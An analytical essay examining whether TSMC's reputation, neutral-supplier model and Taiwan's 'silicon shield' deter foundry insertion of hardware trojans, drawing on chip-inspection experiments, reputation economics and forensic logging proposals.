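# Taiwan's silicon shield and TSMC's neutral-supplier model as a restraint on chip tampering

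## The argument that a foundry would never dare to tamper

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, which other companies design. Nvidia, for example, designs the processors that run much of today's artificial intelligence but owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to TSMC to be made. Nobody can completely check a modern chip after it is made, so Nvidia has to trust that TSMC built what it asked for. One reason to trust TSMC is that it would seem to have far too much to lose from hiding anything in a chip. Its business depends on its customers' confidence, and Taiwan's security may depend in part on TSMC.

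### How a design becomes a chip

Chip design and manufacture became separate businesses because factories became so expensive. The computer designer Charles Thacker described the change in "A gloomy look at the integrity of hardware" (*Communications of the ACM*, September 2017). The first chip factory he dealt with, in the mid-1970s, cost about $15 million, or $75 million in 2017 money. By 2017 a modern one cost about $15 billion. A plant that expensive pays for itself only if it runs full, and few companies sell enough of their own chips to fill one. This led to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and fabless designers, which design chips and pay foundries to make them.

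In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) describe how a chip is designed and made. Engineers at the design company first specify what the circuit should do, using a language that resembles computer code. Software turns this text into a list of logic gates (the basic switches of a digital circuit) and the connections between them. Another program positions each gate on the chip and draws the wires in several layers. The resulting layout file contains only the geometric shapes to print. The designer sends this file to the foundry, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer onto a disc of silicon. The foundry usually delivers in about three months. Testing and packaging follow.

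Before sending the design file to the foundry, engineers can simulate the circuit and compare each version of the design with the one before it. These checks cannot detect a change that the foundry makes afterwards. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni point out in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that every description of the design is still correct in that case, and only the silicon differs.

Designers test chips heavily, feeding in signals and checking the outputs, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A circuit that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a tester that tried a billion pairs a second would need around 10^22 years to get through them. A real processor is far more complicated, and its behaviour also depends on what it did earlier. So testing is good at catching manufacturing faults, which tend to cause errors on many inputs, and much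 worse at catching a change designed to have no visible effect during tests.

The customer can also look inside the chip. According to Thacker, a modern chip has over 100 layers, with tolerances close to the size of atoms. Opening a chip to examine them generally destroys it, so the customer can inspect only a sample and infer the condition of the rest. Trippel and colleagues call comprehensive inspection infeasible. Researchers have had some success with partial inspection, though CASA's *detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a team from Bochum missed some of the changes on the smallest chips it examined.

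### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuitry. It can be added at any stage of the chip's creation, but this section is about trojans added during manufacture. Engineers usually divide a trojan into a trigger, which is the condition that sets it off, and a payload, which is what happens then. The chip works normally until the trigger occurs. Afterwards it might leak secret data, give an attacker control of the machine, or stop working, in which case people call the trojan a "kill switch".

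Software has flaws of this kind too, but a software company can send out a correction, whereas a chip's transistors can't be replaced after it is made. Christof Paar of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy told CORDIS, in *Understanding – and preventing – the malicious hardware Trojan*, that hardware attacks are extremely hard to detect and often impossible to eliminate. Trippel and colleagues cite a 2005 US government finding that untrusted foundries were the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain.

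### TSMC and the silicon shield

The computer scientists Carver Mead and Lynn Conway proposed separating chip design from manufacture in a 1980 textbook. TSMC was founded in 1987, and Thacker credits it with turning this academic exercise into the industry's normal practice. Under its neutral-supplier model, TSMC makes chips for any customer, sells none of its own, and keeps each customer's designs secret from the others. Rival designers can therefore use the same factory without helping a competitor. TSMC has grown into the world's largest foundry with this model.

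The silicon shield is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips helps protect Taiwan from attack by China, which regards the island as its own territory and has not renounced the use of force to take it. The reasoning is that a war would cut off chips that China also needs, and that the prospect of losing them gives the United States and others a reason to come to Taiwan's aid. How much protection this provides is disputed. The argument about tampering requires only that people in Taiwan believe there is some and that it would shrink if the world stopped buying Taiwanese chips.

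### The chain of premises

Put these pieces together and the argument runs as follows.

1. Tampering would come to light. Sooner or later a customer or an independent researcher would find a trojan in chips from TSMC.
2. The finders would blame the foundry, and not the designer, a software supplier or whoever assembled the finished device.
3. Customers would leave, moving their orders to another manufacturer.
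4. The loss of those orders would ruin TSMC.
5. With TSMC ruined, Taiwan would lose the protection of the silicon shield.
6. So nobody in a position to tamper with TSMC's chips will do so.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. Customers cannot punish a foundry for a trojan that nobody finds, or for one they blame on somebody else. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trojan has an 80% chance of being discovered, that the foundry has an 80% chance of being blamed if it is, and that customers have an 80% chance of leaving if they blame the foundry. The chance that all three happen is about 51%. A company facing an even chance of ruin would still be irrational to tamper for any ordinary commercial gain, so the argument can tolerate some doubt about each premise. It is weaker if one of them is close to false. If a trojan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, the chance that the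 foundry loses customers over it is at most one in a thousand, however angry they would be.

People often describe TSMC as neutral, which can mean either of two things. Supply neutrality is the willingness to sell to any customer, whatever its country. Manufacturing integrity, which is the subject of the argument above, means making exactly the chip that the customer designed. A foundry can lose supply neutrality and keep manufacturing integrity. If it complies with a US export rule that forbids it to sell advanced chips to certain Chinese firms, it is no longer neutral in its choice of customers, but the chips it ships to everyone else may still match their designs exactly. Evidence that TSMC turns customers away under political pressure is therefore not evidence of tampering, and customers' calm about such refusals is weak evidence of how they would react to a trojan.

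The largest gap in the argument is between the fifth premise and the conclusion. Even if all five premises are true, they support only the claim that TSMC's management, acting freely and in the company's interest, will not tamper, whereas the conclusion is that *nobody* will. An employee might secretly work for a foreign intelligence service, or a hacker might get into the computers that hold customers' layout files. Both are forms of penetration, which here means acting inside the foundry or its suppliers without management's knowledge. An outside state, meaning a government other than Taiwan's, might also try coercion, which here means getting management to cooperate by threat, legal order, payment or ownership. Management would then know about the tampering and choose whether to allow it, but it would be weighing the danger of exposure against whatever the state had threatened or offered.

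The losses in premises 4 and 5 fall on TSMC and Taiwan. They restrain another party only to the extent that it shares those losses or needs help from someone who does. An intelligence service with its own person inside the factory may neither share the losses nor need such help.

### Deterrence in the technical literature

Researchers on hardware security mostly write about how to detect trojans and say little about why anyone would or wouldn't plant one. Polian and colleagues do ask why a foundry would want to sabotage its customers' circuits, and they find the usual explanations unconvincing. In one of their examples, a piece of military or industrial equipment shuts itself down if someone moves it from its permitted location. A buyer under an export ban might want to bribe the foundry to disable this protection. But the buyer would be unlikely to know which foundry was going to make the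 chips, and so many things would have to go right that Polian and colleagues consider the scenario closer to a conspiracy theory than to a realistic threat. In another example, the foundry profits by buying back equipment that contains its doctored chips and selling the data it extracts. Doing this on any scale would attract attention and probably lead to discovery, followed by huge legal claims and the complete collapse of the foundry's reputation.

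They also explain why foundries are especially exposed to such punishment. An anonymous attacker who steals the keys from a smart card can disappear, but foundries are few, their locations are well known, and they cannot move their equipment elsewhere to escape. A foundry is therefore "pretty easy to hold accountable". This is the best short statement of premises 1, 2 and 4 in the technical literature, and it applies even more to TSMC than to the average foundry, because TSMC is larger and has more to lose.

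The argument from missing motives fits TSMC less well. It is public knowledge that TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so a would-be briber would know which foundry to approach. Both examples also involve commercial motives. A state that wanted access to a rival's data centres, or the ability to switch them off in a war, would value a trojan far more than a smuggler or a data thief would. Polian and colleagues themselves say it would be wrong to rule out foundry trojans based on their argument.

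The other statement is in Thacker's essay, which introduced *Exploiting the Analog Properties of Digital Circuits For Malicious Hardware*, an article by Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and three co-authors about a trojan called A2. The team had a processor made with a very small extra circuit. A program with ordinary user rights could trigger the circuit and gain privileges that the processor should have refused, and this worked on the finished chip. Two years later, Trippel and colleagues still ranked A2 as the stealthiest and most controllable attack of its type. Yang's team had added the circuit to its own design, so the experiment shows that such a chip is possible but is not evidence of how a real foundry behaves.

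Thacker asked whether the A2 attack was realistic, and replied with the reputational argument that certainly no foundry wants to damage its business by being "identified as untrustworthy". But technical defences against the attack looked doubtful to him, so he suggested that a third party trusted by both the foundry and its customers should monitor the factory and certify its conduct, much as inspectors verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Such monitoring would seem unnecessary if fear for its reputation were enough to deter a foundry. Discovery is the weakest step in the reputational argument, and a monitor would make it more likely. A monitor might also notice a corrupt employee as well as corrupt management.

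### The public record

Writing in about 2016, Polian and colleagues knew of no fully documented case of a foundry trojan. The best-known candidate, a backdoor that two researchers reported in a military chip in 2012, had turned out to be an undocumented testing feature.

There still appears to be no publicly documented case of a foundry tampering with a chip at the end of 2026. The closest reports concern extra chips added to devices. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 on extra chips in the motherboards of data-centre computers. ACM Queue classes this as an assembly attack, in which someone adds a chip to a device, rather than a trojan in a chip's own layout, and treats the reported events as unverifiable. In October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы* that spy chips had been found in Trezor wallets, small devices that guard the keys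 to their owners' cryptocurrency. A foreign chip inside a finished device suggests tampering during assembly or delivery more than at a foundry. Researchers who build trojan detectors still test them on artificial examples. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) criticise the public test cases as small and hand-crafted, and present software they wrote to generate larger ones.

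Foundries have operated for four decades without a known trojan, which is some evidence that the deterrent works. The evidence isn't strong, because a trojan good enough to escape detection would leave the same clean record. Attackers may also have avoided foundries because they have easier targets. Hicks told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Chip Backdoors*, that inserting a trojan into the design code, or into a ready-made block that a designer buys, is a lot easier than doing it at the foundry, and he expected those attacks to come first.

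### Vendors and intruders

Technical research on a neighbouring industry also bears on the step from "TSMC will not" to "nobody will". Chip designers depend on specialised design software, and three large vendors dominate that market. Polian and colleagues consider, one by one, who might turn this software into a tool for planting trojans.

They think the large vendors themselves are unlikely to do it. The risk of detection is high and the consequences would be devastating, since customers would write their own tools or back open-source ones. They reason similarly about a vendor whose government orders it to cooperate. If such an order became public, foreign companies would break with the vendor, and other governments would sponsor national suppliers. Their deterrence argument therefore partly covers what this report calls coercion. But most of the harm they list would fall on the vendor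 and its industry, and a secret service may not care much about either.

An attacker could also break into a chip designer's network and replace the genuine software with a doctored copy without the vendor's knowledge. Break-ins at companies are common, and in many cases nobody finds out who was responsible. Polian and colleagues call this route realistic and conclude that it comes with "far less deterrence" than a vendor's own misconduct.

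Their intruder breaks into the *customer's* network, so the example doesn't show how hard it would be to get into a foundry or alter a layout there unnoticed. The reasoning still applies, though. They expected foundries to behave because foundries are few, well known and tied to their buildings. An intruder is none of these things, and if the trojan were discovered, the foundry would have to answer to its customers. TSMC's fear of exposure can still help, but only indirectly, by giving the company a strong reason to watch its staff and secure its computers. None of the five premises concerns whether it does so well enough.

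## What TSMC promises its customers and what it would lose

How much TSMC would lose over a trojan depends on what its customers trust it to do and how much it earns from that trust. TSMC publishes a good deal about both. In the early 1980s, economists showed how large a seller's future profits must be to make cheating unprofitable, and their reasoning can give a rough estimate of how strong the deterrent is.

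### A factory with no chips of its own

Before TSMC opened in 1987, a company without a factory had to ask another chipmaker to make its chips. According to Chip History's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry*, chipmakers did this work as a side business to fill spare capacity, and they competed with the companies they supplied. A customer had to hand its layout file, which contains essentially the whole design, to a company that might sell a similar chip. The supplier could learn from the file, or delay the customer's order when its own products were selling well.

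Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, removed this conflict by promising that TSMC would never sell chips of its own. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes this commitment as the foundation of its customers' trust. Nvidia and AMD, for example, compete to sell AI processors, but TSMC manufactures for both and earns money whichever wins.

TSMC's neutral-supplier model also removes one motive for tampering. A foundry that sold its own processors might gain if a customer's competing processor failed. Intel and Samsung sell their own chips and offer to make chips for other companies, so they have this motive at least in theory. TSMC would lose orders if Nvidia's chips failed and would have no chips of its own to sell in their place. But the model doesn't weaken any reasons a government might have for wanting a way into Nvidia's chips.

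TSMC does some design work. It and its partners offer customers around 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks and related items to build into their chips, and TSMC developed some of these itself. This doesn't break the promise, because the customer still owns and sells the finished product. But a customer's chip may contain circuitry that TSMC designed.

### Trust and confidentiality

TSMC lists four core values: integrity, commitment, innovation and customer trust. Under integrity, it promises to tell the truth and to respect other companies' intellectual property. It writes of its customers that "we value their ability to compete as we value our own". In the annual report for 2024, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, counts customer trust as one of the company's three strengths, alongside its technology and its manufacturing. He attributes TSMC's success to the pure-play model, in which a foundry only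 makes other companies' chips.

TSMC has kept its promise not to compete with its customers for almost forty years, even though breaking it might have been very profitable. This suggests that TSMC values their trust highly, and it is better evidence than a published list of values, which any company can write. But the promise is easy to check, because everyone would notice if TSMC started selling its own processors. Keeping it doesn't show that customers' chips match their designs, which is harder to check because a customer can't inspect every transistor.

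TSMC relies on rules and certificates for confidentiality, which is harder to check than neutrality. It reports that only authorised staff can see each customer's engineering and production data, and that it holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Its accounts also give the revenue from its biggest customers without naming them. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* reports that Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied "We don't discuss that" when asked about customer rankings.

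Nenni (2025), in *Why TSMC is Known as the Trusted Foundry*, writes that TSMC keeps a strict firewall between customers' designs and has handled thousands of customers' secrets without leaks or misuse. He gives no data, so his article is better evidence of TSMC's reputation in the industry than of its actual security. But the deterrence argument depends on that reputation, because TSMC stands to lose it.

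Access controls exist mainly to keep designs secret, but they also make tampering harder, since an employee who can't open a file can't change it. But someone at the foundry has to open each design to prepare it for manufacture.

### The money at stake

In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$3,809 billion (New Taiwan dollars) for the year. The research firm TrendForce put this at $122.54 billion, or 69.9% of the world foundry market, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC puts its share at 40% because it defines the market more broadly to include packaging, testing and most companies that make their own chips.

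Its sales have grown quickly since then. The table shows the four most recent quarters, from results published by TSMC (2026) and the business press. Profits are converted to dollars at the exchange rate implied by each quarter's revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue (US$ billion) | Net profit (NT$ billion) | Net profit (US$ billion) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 33.73 | 505.74 | 16.3 | TSMC |
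| January–March 2026 | 35.90 | 572.48 | 18.1 | TSMC |
| April–June 2026 | 40.20 | 706.56 | 22.4 | TSMC |
| July–September 2026 | 46.72 | 763.06 | 23.9 | Nordqvist |
| Total | 156.55 | 2,547.84 | 80.7 | |

TSMC's net profit was about 51% of revenue in the latest quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, made up 68% of revenue.

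TSMC's ten largest customers provided 76% of its revenue in 2024, up from 68% in 2022. The largest customer in 2025 paid NT$726.9 billion, or 19% of the total. Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* identifies it as Nvidia, which had accounted for 12% the year before. The accounts mention only "client A" and "client B", but Nvidia's chief executive had already said that his company was TSMC's biggest customer, according to a *Taiwan News* article that user nl reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Client B, presumably Apple, paid about NT$645 billion, or 17%. Customers with headquarters in North America provided 75% of revenue, and Chinese customers 9%.

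So although TSMC has hundreds of customers, decisions at about ten companies would determine most of its losses.

### Why honesty can pay

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a seller would keep a promise that no court can enforce. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A seller can promise good work and save money by delivering bad work, but then all the buyers hear about it and never come back. The seller therefore compares the one-time gain from cheating with the profit it would have made on future sales. If it sells at cost, it has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. It stays honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

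A price above cost should attract competitors, who would push it down again. Klein and Leffler answered that firms compete by spending money they could never recover if their customers left, for example on advertising a brand. This spending uses up the excess profit, so an honest firm earns only a normal return overall. But once it has spent the money, it can earn it back only by continuing to sell at the higher price, so the investment works as collateral.

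TSMC's factories are a good example of such collateral, although it didn't build them to reassure anyone. It spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, and a chip factory without orders is worth far less than it cost. Net profit somewhat understates what TSMC would lose if orders stopped. Accountants subtract part of each factory's cost from profit every year, but TSMC has already spent that money and wouldn't get it back.

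Carl Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the margin has to be. Suppose that a good product costs c to make, that the worst product anyone would buy costs c₀, and that r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover which one they got. The lowest price that keeps a seller honest is

price = c + r × (c − c₀)

For example, suppose a good product costs $100 to make, a bad one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10%. The formula gives a price of $104. A seller who cheats makes $44 on each unit, but only once. An honest seller makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, and at 10% those later payments are worth $40 today. Both sellers therefore make $44, and at any higher price honesty earns more.

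Shapiro also explained why competitors don't undercut the $104 price. Buyers have no reason to trust a new firm, so it has to sell its good product at the bad product's price, $60, until it has proved itself. The $40 it loses at first is an investment in reputation, and the return is the $4 margin it then earns each period, which has a present value of exactly $40.

The required price depends heavily on how long buyers take to find out. If they needed five years instead of one, r would be about 61% and the price would have to be about $124. This makes the theory harder to apply to trojans, which might stay hidden for years or for good. Klein, Leffler and Shapiro all assumed that buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but using a chip with a trojan may reveal nothing until the trigger occurs. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) uses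 the term "credence" qualities for those that buyers can't easily judge even after purchase, and manufacturing integrity is one of them.

The gain from cheating is also different. In Shapiro's model, the seller gains by saving money on production, and customers who know roughly what good and bad products cost to make can tell whether the price is high enough to keep the seller honest. A trojan saves the foundry no money, so the gain would have to come from whoever wanted the chip altered, and TSMC's customers can't know how much that might be. TSMC's very high margins give it plenty to lose, but they are high mostly because few companies can make the most advanced chips, not because anyone set them to outweigh a foreign government's offer.

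### The condition for honesty

The future profit that a supplier forfeits if it is caught cheating works like a deposit that its customers hold, or a *reputational bond*. It is simple to work out how large a gain such a bond can outweigh. Let

- V be the present value of all the foundry's future profit,
- p be the chance that someone discovers the trojan,
- b be the chance that people blame the foundry if so,
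- s be the share of future profit that the foundry then loses, and
- G be what it gains by tampering.

If the foundry stays honest, it has V. If it tampers, it gets G and keeps V, except that with probability p × b it loses the share s. On average it then has G + V − (p × b × s × V). Honesty is therefore the better choice when

G < p × b × s × V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposure. The formula also covers threats, because avoiding a $5 billion punishment is worth $5 billion to the foundry and counts towards G.

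Suppose a foundry makes $60 billion every year, indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of that income, V, is $60 billion / 0.1 = $600 billion. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the expected loss at a 10% chance of discovery is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $600 billion = $24 billion. At a 1% chance, it is $2.4 billion.

TSMC's profit over the last four reported quarters was $80.7 billion, which makes V about $807 billion. The values of p, b and s below are still made up.

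| Chance of discovery | Expected loss if V = $600 billion | Expected loss if V = $807 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $24 billion | $32 billion |
| 1% | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 0.01% | $24 million | $32 million |

No smuggler or data thief is going to offer TSMC $3 billion, so the deterrent holds against ordinary crime unless discovery is almost impossible. Using TSMC's actual, higher profit instead of the illustrative figure changes the result by about a third, but people could reasonably disagree about p, the probability of discovery, by a factor of a hundred or more. More precise accounts of TSMC's finances would therefore do little to settle how strong the deterrent is.

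The result also depends on the other assumptions. If Nvidia were the victim and the only customer to leave, s would be about 0.19 instead of 0.5 (assuming that Nvidia's share of profit equals its share of revenue). The expected loss at a 10% chance of discovery would then be $12 billion. If the ten largest customers all left, s would be around 0.76. A high V may also come with a low s, because TSMC is so profitable partly because it has few rivals, which also makes it hard for customers to go elsewhere.

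V depends on how fast profit grows and how likely the business is to survive. If profit grew by 5% a year forever, V would double. If instead there were a 5% chance each year that a war or some other disaster ended the business, V would fall to about $510 billion. A company that expects to lose everything soon anyway has less reason to protect its reputation. The deterrent is also weaker if the loss would come later, since at a discount rate of 10%, a loss that starts ten years from now counts for less than 40% of the same loss today.

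### Penalties in a game between manufacturer and tester

The chance of discovery, which the formula treats as fixed, depends on what customers test for, and a clever attacker would choose a trojan they are unlikely to look for. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models this as a contest between a malicious manufacturer and a tester.

The manufacturer picks one type of trojan to insert. The tester lacks the resources to look for every type, so it picks a few. If the inserted type is among them, the tester always finds the trojan and the manufacturer pays a fine. The fine stands for all the possible consequences of being caught, such as legal penalties, a cancelled contract and a damaged reputation. If the tester misses the trojan, it does its damage, and the manufacturer gains as much as the tester loses.

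In the worked example, the manufacturer chooses among four trojans, which do 1, 2, 4 and 12 units of damage, and the tester can look for two at a time. Both sides choose at random, with calculated odds, because the other side could exploit a predictable choice. With a fine of 8, the manufacturer inserts the mildest trojan about 32% of the time and the most damaging one only about 15% of the time, because the tester looks for that one most often. At that fine the manufacturer loses on average, and it would break even at a fine of about 3.

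Saad and colleagues also consider players who misjudge probabilities as psychologists have found people tend to, treating small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. The tester then concentrates too much on the most damaging trojans, the manufacturer switches to milder ones that the tester neglects, and the break-even fine rises to about 4. The numbers are illustrative because there is no real data on such contests, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

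The manufacturer in this game has to insert a trojan, so the game can't directly show when a penalty would prevent tampering. If leaving the chip alone were an option with a payoff of zero, a rational manufacturer would choose it whenever the fine was above the break-even level of 3, because every trojan would then lose it money on average. The break-even fine is therefore also the threshold for deterrence.

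The break-even fine is small compared with the damage from a trojan that does 12 units of harm, because the tester is very good. It covers half of all possible trojans every time, and its tests never fail. At that fine, it catches the mildest trojan about 25% of the time and the worst about 80% of the time. By the same payoff rule, if the chance of catching a trojan were only 1%, the fine would have to be 99 times the damage. The game therefore supports the formula's conclusion that a moderate penalty is enough when testing is good, but even an enormous one may not be enough when testing is very poor.

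The fine in the game also differs from a lost reputation because the manufacturer pays it to the tester. A customer that leaves TSMC gets none of the profit TSMC loses and has to find another manufacturer, so it may be reluctant to punish TSMC by leaving.

### The company and its employees

The formula treats TSMC as a single person who gets both the gain and the loss. But TSMC and its subsidiaries employ more than 90,000 people, and TSMC's shareholders would bear most of the loss.

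Suppose someone offers an engineer $2 million to alter a design. If caught, the engineer would lose a good career and perhaps go to prison, which we can treat as a $10 million loss. If the trojan has a 10% chance of being discovered and investigators then have a 50% chance of tracing it to the engineer, the engineer's expected loss is $500,000, a quarter of the bribe. On the earlier assumptions, TSMC's expected loss from the same act is $32 billion. These numbers are invented too, but the gap between the two losses is so large that changing the numbers would make little difference. An attacker with a choice would much rather bribe one engineer than buy the whole company's cooperation.

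Managers' interests don't fully match the company's either. A manager who owned 0.001% of TSMC's shares would bear about $320,000 of that $32 billion. A manager who expected to retire and sell those shares before anyone found the trojan might bear almost none of it.

A company can narrow the gap between what it has to lose and what its employees have to lose by making their jobs worth keeping. Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, argued that officials who earn more than they could elsewhere will be less willing to take bribes, because they have more to lose if dismissed. Klein and Leffler later applied the same reasoning to firms. TSMC aims to pay above the industry average, so its employees have something at stake, but no plausible salary would give an engineer as much to lose as the company has.

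The company can also spend money on making it more likely that it will catch the person responsible.

### Recording who changed a design

In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha propose a way to do it. They start from the premise that a foundry has legitimate reasons to edit a customer's layout file. For instance, it may need to widen a line that is too fine for its machines to print. The file that goes to the mask printer is therefore never quite the one the customer sent, and a malicious change could be hidden among the routine ones.

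In their scheme, each workstation that handles the file contains a small security chip, and the work proceeds as follows.

1. The security chip checks that nobody has replaced the logging software, and computes a short digital fingerprint of that software and the customer's original file. Any change to either would produce a different fingerprint.
2. As a worker edits the design, the software records each change, along with the worker's login, the workstation and the time.
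3. When the worker finishes, the security chip adds these records to the fingerprint and signs it. The foundry sends everything to the customer, who repeats the calculation and can see whether the record is complete.
4. The same happens when another machine converts the layout into masks, and again when the masks are printed.
5. The foundry prints the final fingerprint on the chip itself, either as a tiny pattern in an unused area or as a row of connections that the customer can read electronically.

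A customer who later becomes suspicious can compare the fingerprint on the chip with the stored records. If the foundry also printed the full records on the chip, investigators can find where the design changed and who was logged in. The full records take up very little space. Bloom and colleagues estimate 312 bits for each logged step, or 936 transistors per mask for three steps, while a modern processor has billions of transistors.

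The scheme raises the chance that tampering is discovered and the chance that the employee responsible is identified. In the earlier example, if these chances rose from 10% and 50% to 50% and 90%, the engineer's expected loss would rise from $500,000 to $4.5 million, and the $2 million bribe would no longer be worth taking. The effect on TSMC is less clear. The records would make it hard for TSMC to blame the customer's designers for a change made at the foundry. But they might also let TSMC point to one guilty employee, and customers might forgive the company if it had caught the culprit itself.

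Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the scheme's limits. It detects tampering but doesn't prevent it. A skilled attacker might etch over the printed fingerprint or get around the security chip, which isn't built to withstand someone who can open the computer. The scheme also covers only the steps up to the masks, on the assumption that nobody can usefully alter them afterwards. The customer still has to recognise a malicious edit among many harmless ones.

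The security system also depends on the foundry's owner being honest. Bloom and colleagues accept that a competitor might bribe an employee, but they trust owners because they are "legally and financially obligated to provide a trustworthy service". The system therefore assumes that the reputational argument holds. If a government had forced TSMC's management to cooperate, the people in charge of the logging would have something to hide. They could open the workstations themselves, or give the customer the fingerprint of a doctored editing program and claim it was the genuine program's.

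## Whether customers would find out, blame the foundry and leave

TSMC's expected loss from a trojan is p × b × s × V, where p is the probability that someone would discover the trojan, b is the probability that people would then blame the foundry, s is the share of its future profit that the foundry would lose as a result, and V is the value of that profit. TSMC's accounts help to estimate only V.

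### Discovery

In the best public test of chip inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which chipmakers name after lengths of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation with smaller parts.

Thorben Moos had designed chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their design files. CASA explains that nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos edited the design files instead. These chips consist mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation, with blank filler cells in the gaps. Moos made ten edits to each file at random positions. Four edits left the chip with a working cell where the file showed filler, as if the foundry had added one. The other six left the chip with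 a different working cell from the one in the file. In total, 40 of the 3.4 million cells no longer matched.

The rest of the team had to find the 40 mismatches without knowing where they were. They ground and etched away the back of each chip to reach the lowest layer, which contains the cells, and took several thousand pictures of it with an electron microscope. Their software lined up the pictures with the design file and checked every cell. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for the metal contacts that only working cells have. It compared each working cell with another of the same type on the same chip.

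| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, many of them caused by dust or debris. A person can check 517 suspicious cells by eye, so the false alarms matter little. The three misses are more worrying because they were all on the newest chip.

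Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same pictures with a better method and found all 40 changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the pictures but do different things, and the 28 nm chip had the most of these. Because Moos chose his changes at random and a skilled attacker wouldn't, the success rate overstates the chance of catching such an attacker. Sharper pictures of the same kind may not help much, because the resemblance comes mainly from how the cells are designed. Designers can leave the look-alike cells out of sensitive chips, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to add very little overhead.

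Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing a circuit from a finished chip or from similar low-level data. Most of the papers that took real chips apart and named a generation dealt with 28 nm or older. The 28 nm generation dates from about 2010, and TSMC's most valuable customers now order chips at 5 nm and below. Only four of the papers covered the fin-shaped transistors that chipmakers introduced around 2012, and by the time those four appeared the industry had begun moving to another design. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that academic researchers don't seem able to reconstruct the circuits of advanced chips, which therefore "cannot be properly verified". Companies and governments may have better methods that they don't publish.

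Larger chips also take longer to image. The 28 nm chip had an area of about one square millimetre, and imaging its lowest layer took 36 hours. A large AI processor has an area of around 800 square millimetres, so at the same speed one microscope would need more than three years to image that layer. The processor's parts are also smaller, so they would require sharper images, which take longer. A rich customer could buy many microscopes, but it would still need a method that works on such chips.

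Customers have some advantages in detecting tampering. A foundry normally prints every copy of a chip from the same masks, so a trojan in the masks is in every copy, and the customer needs to take apart only a few. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports that a Swiss and American team imaged a chip's interior at a resolution of 4 nm without destroying it. This required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory typically resolve only 300 nm or more. But customers can keep chips and examine them again when better equipment is available, so a foundry that tampered today would also risk being caught by the inspection methods of the 2030s.

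A trojan can also be discovered without inspection. Someone involved might talk, or the victim of an attack that used the trojan might investigate. These routes probably contribute more to p than microscopes do at present, at least for the most advanced chips. They are also harder to estimate, which is one reason the 10% figure in the earlier examples is little more than a guess.

### Blame

The *Red Team vs. Blue Team* experiment also shows how easily an investigator could accuse the wrong party. The foundry made exactly the chips that Moos ordered, and the mismatches came from his later edits to the files. An investigator who had only the chips and the edited files would have concluded that the foundry had tampered with all four.

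A mismatch proves only that the chip differs from the file the customer now has. If the trojan is in the file too, there is no mismatch, and the trojan could have come from one of the customer's own engineers, its design software, or a circuit block it bought from another company. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the design was clean when it left the customer, which excludes these possibilities.

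Even if the change happened later, management may not have been involved. Dorschel and colleagues point out that someone could intercept the file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's storage, and that an employee with access could make the change alone. If the trojan is a separate chip inside the package, the packaging company is also a suspect.

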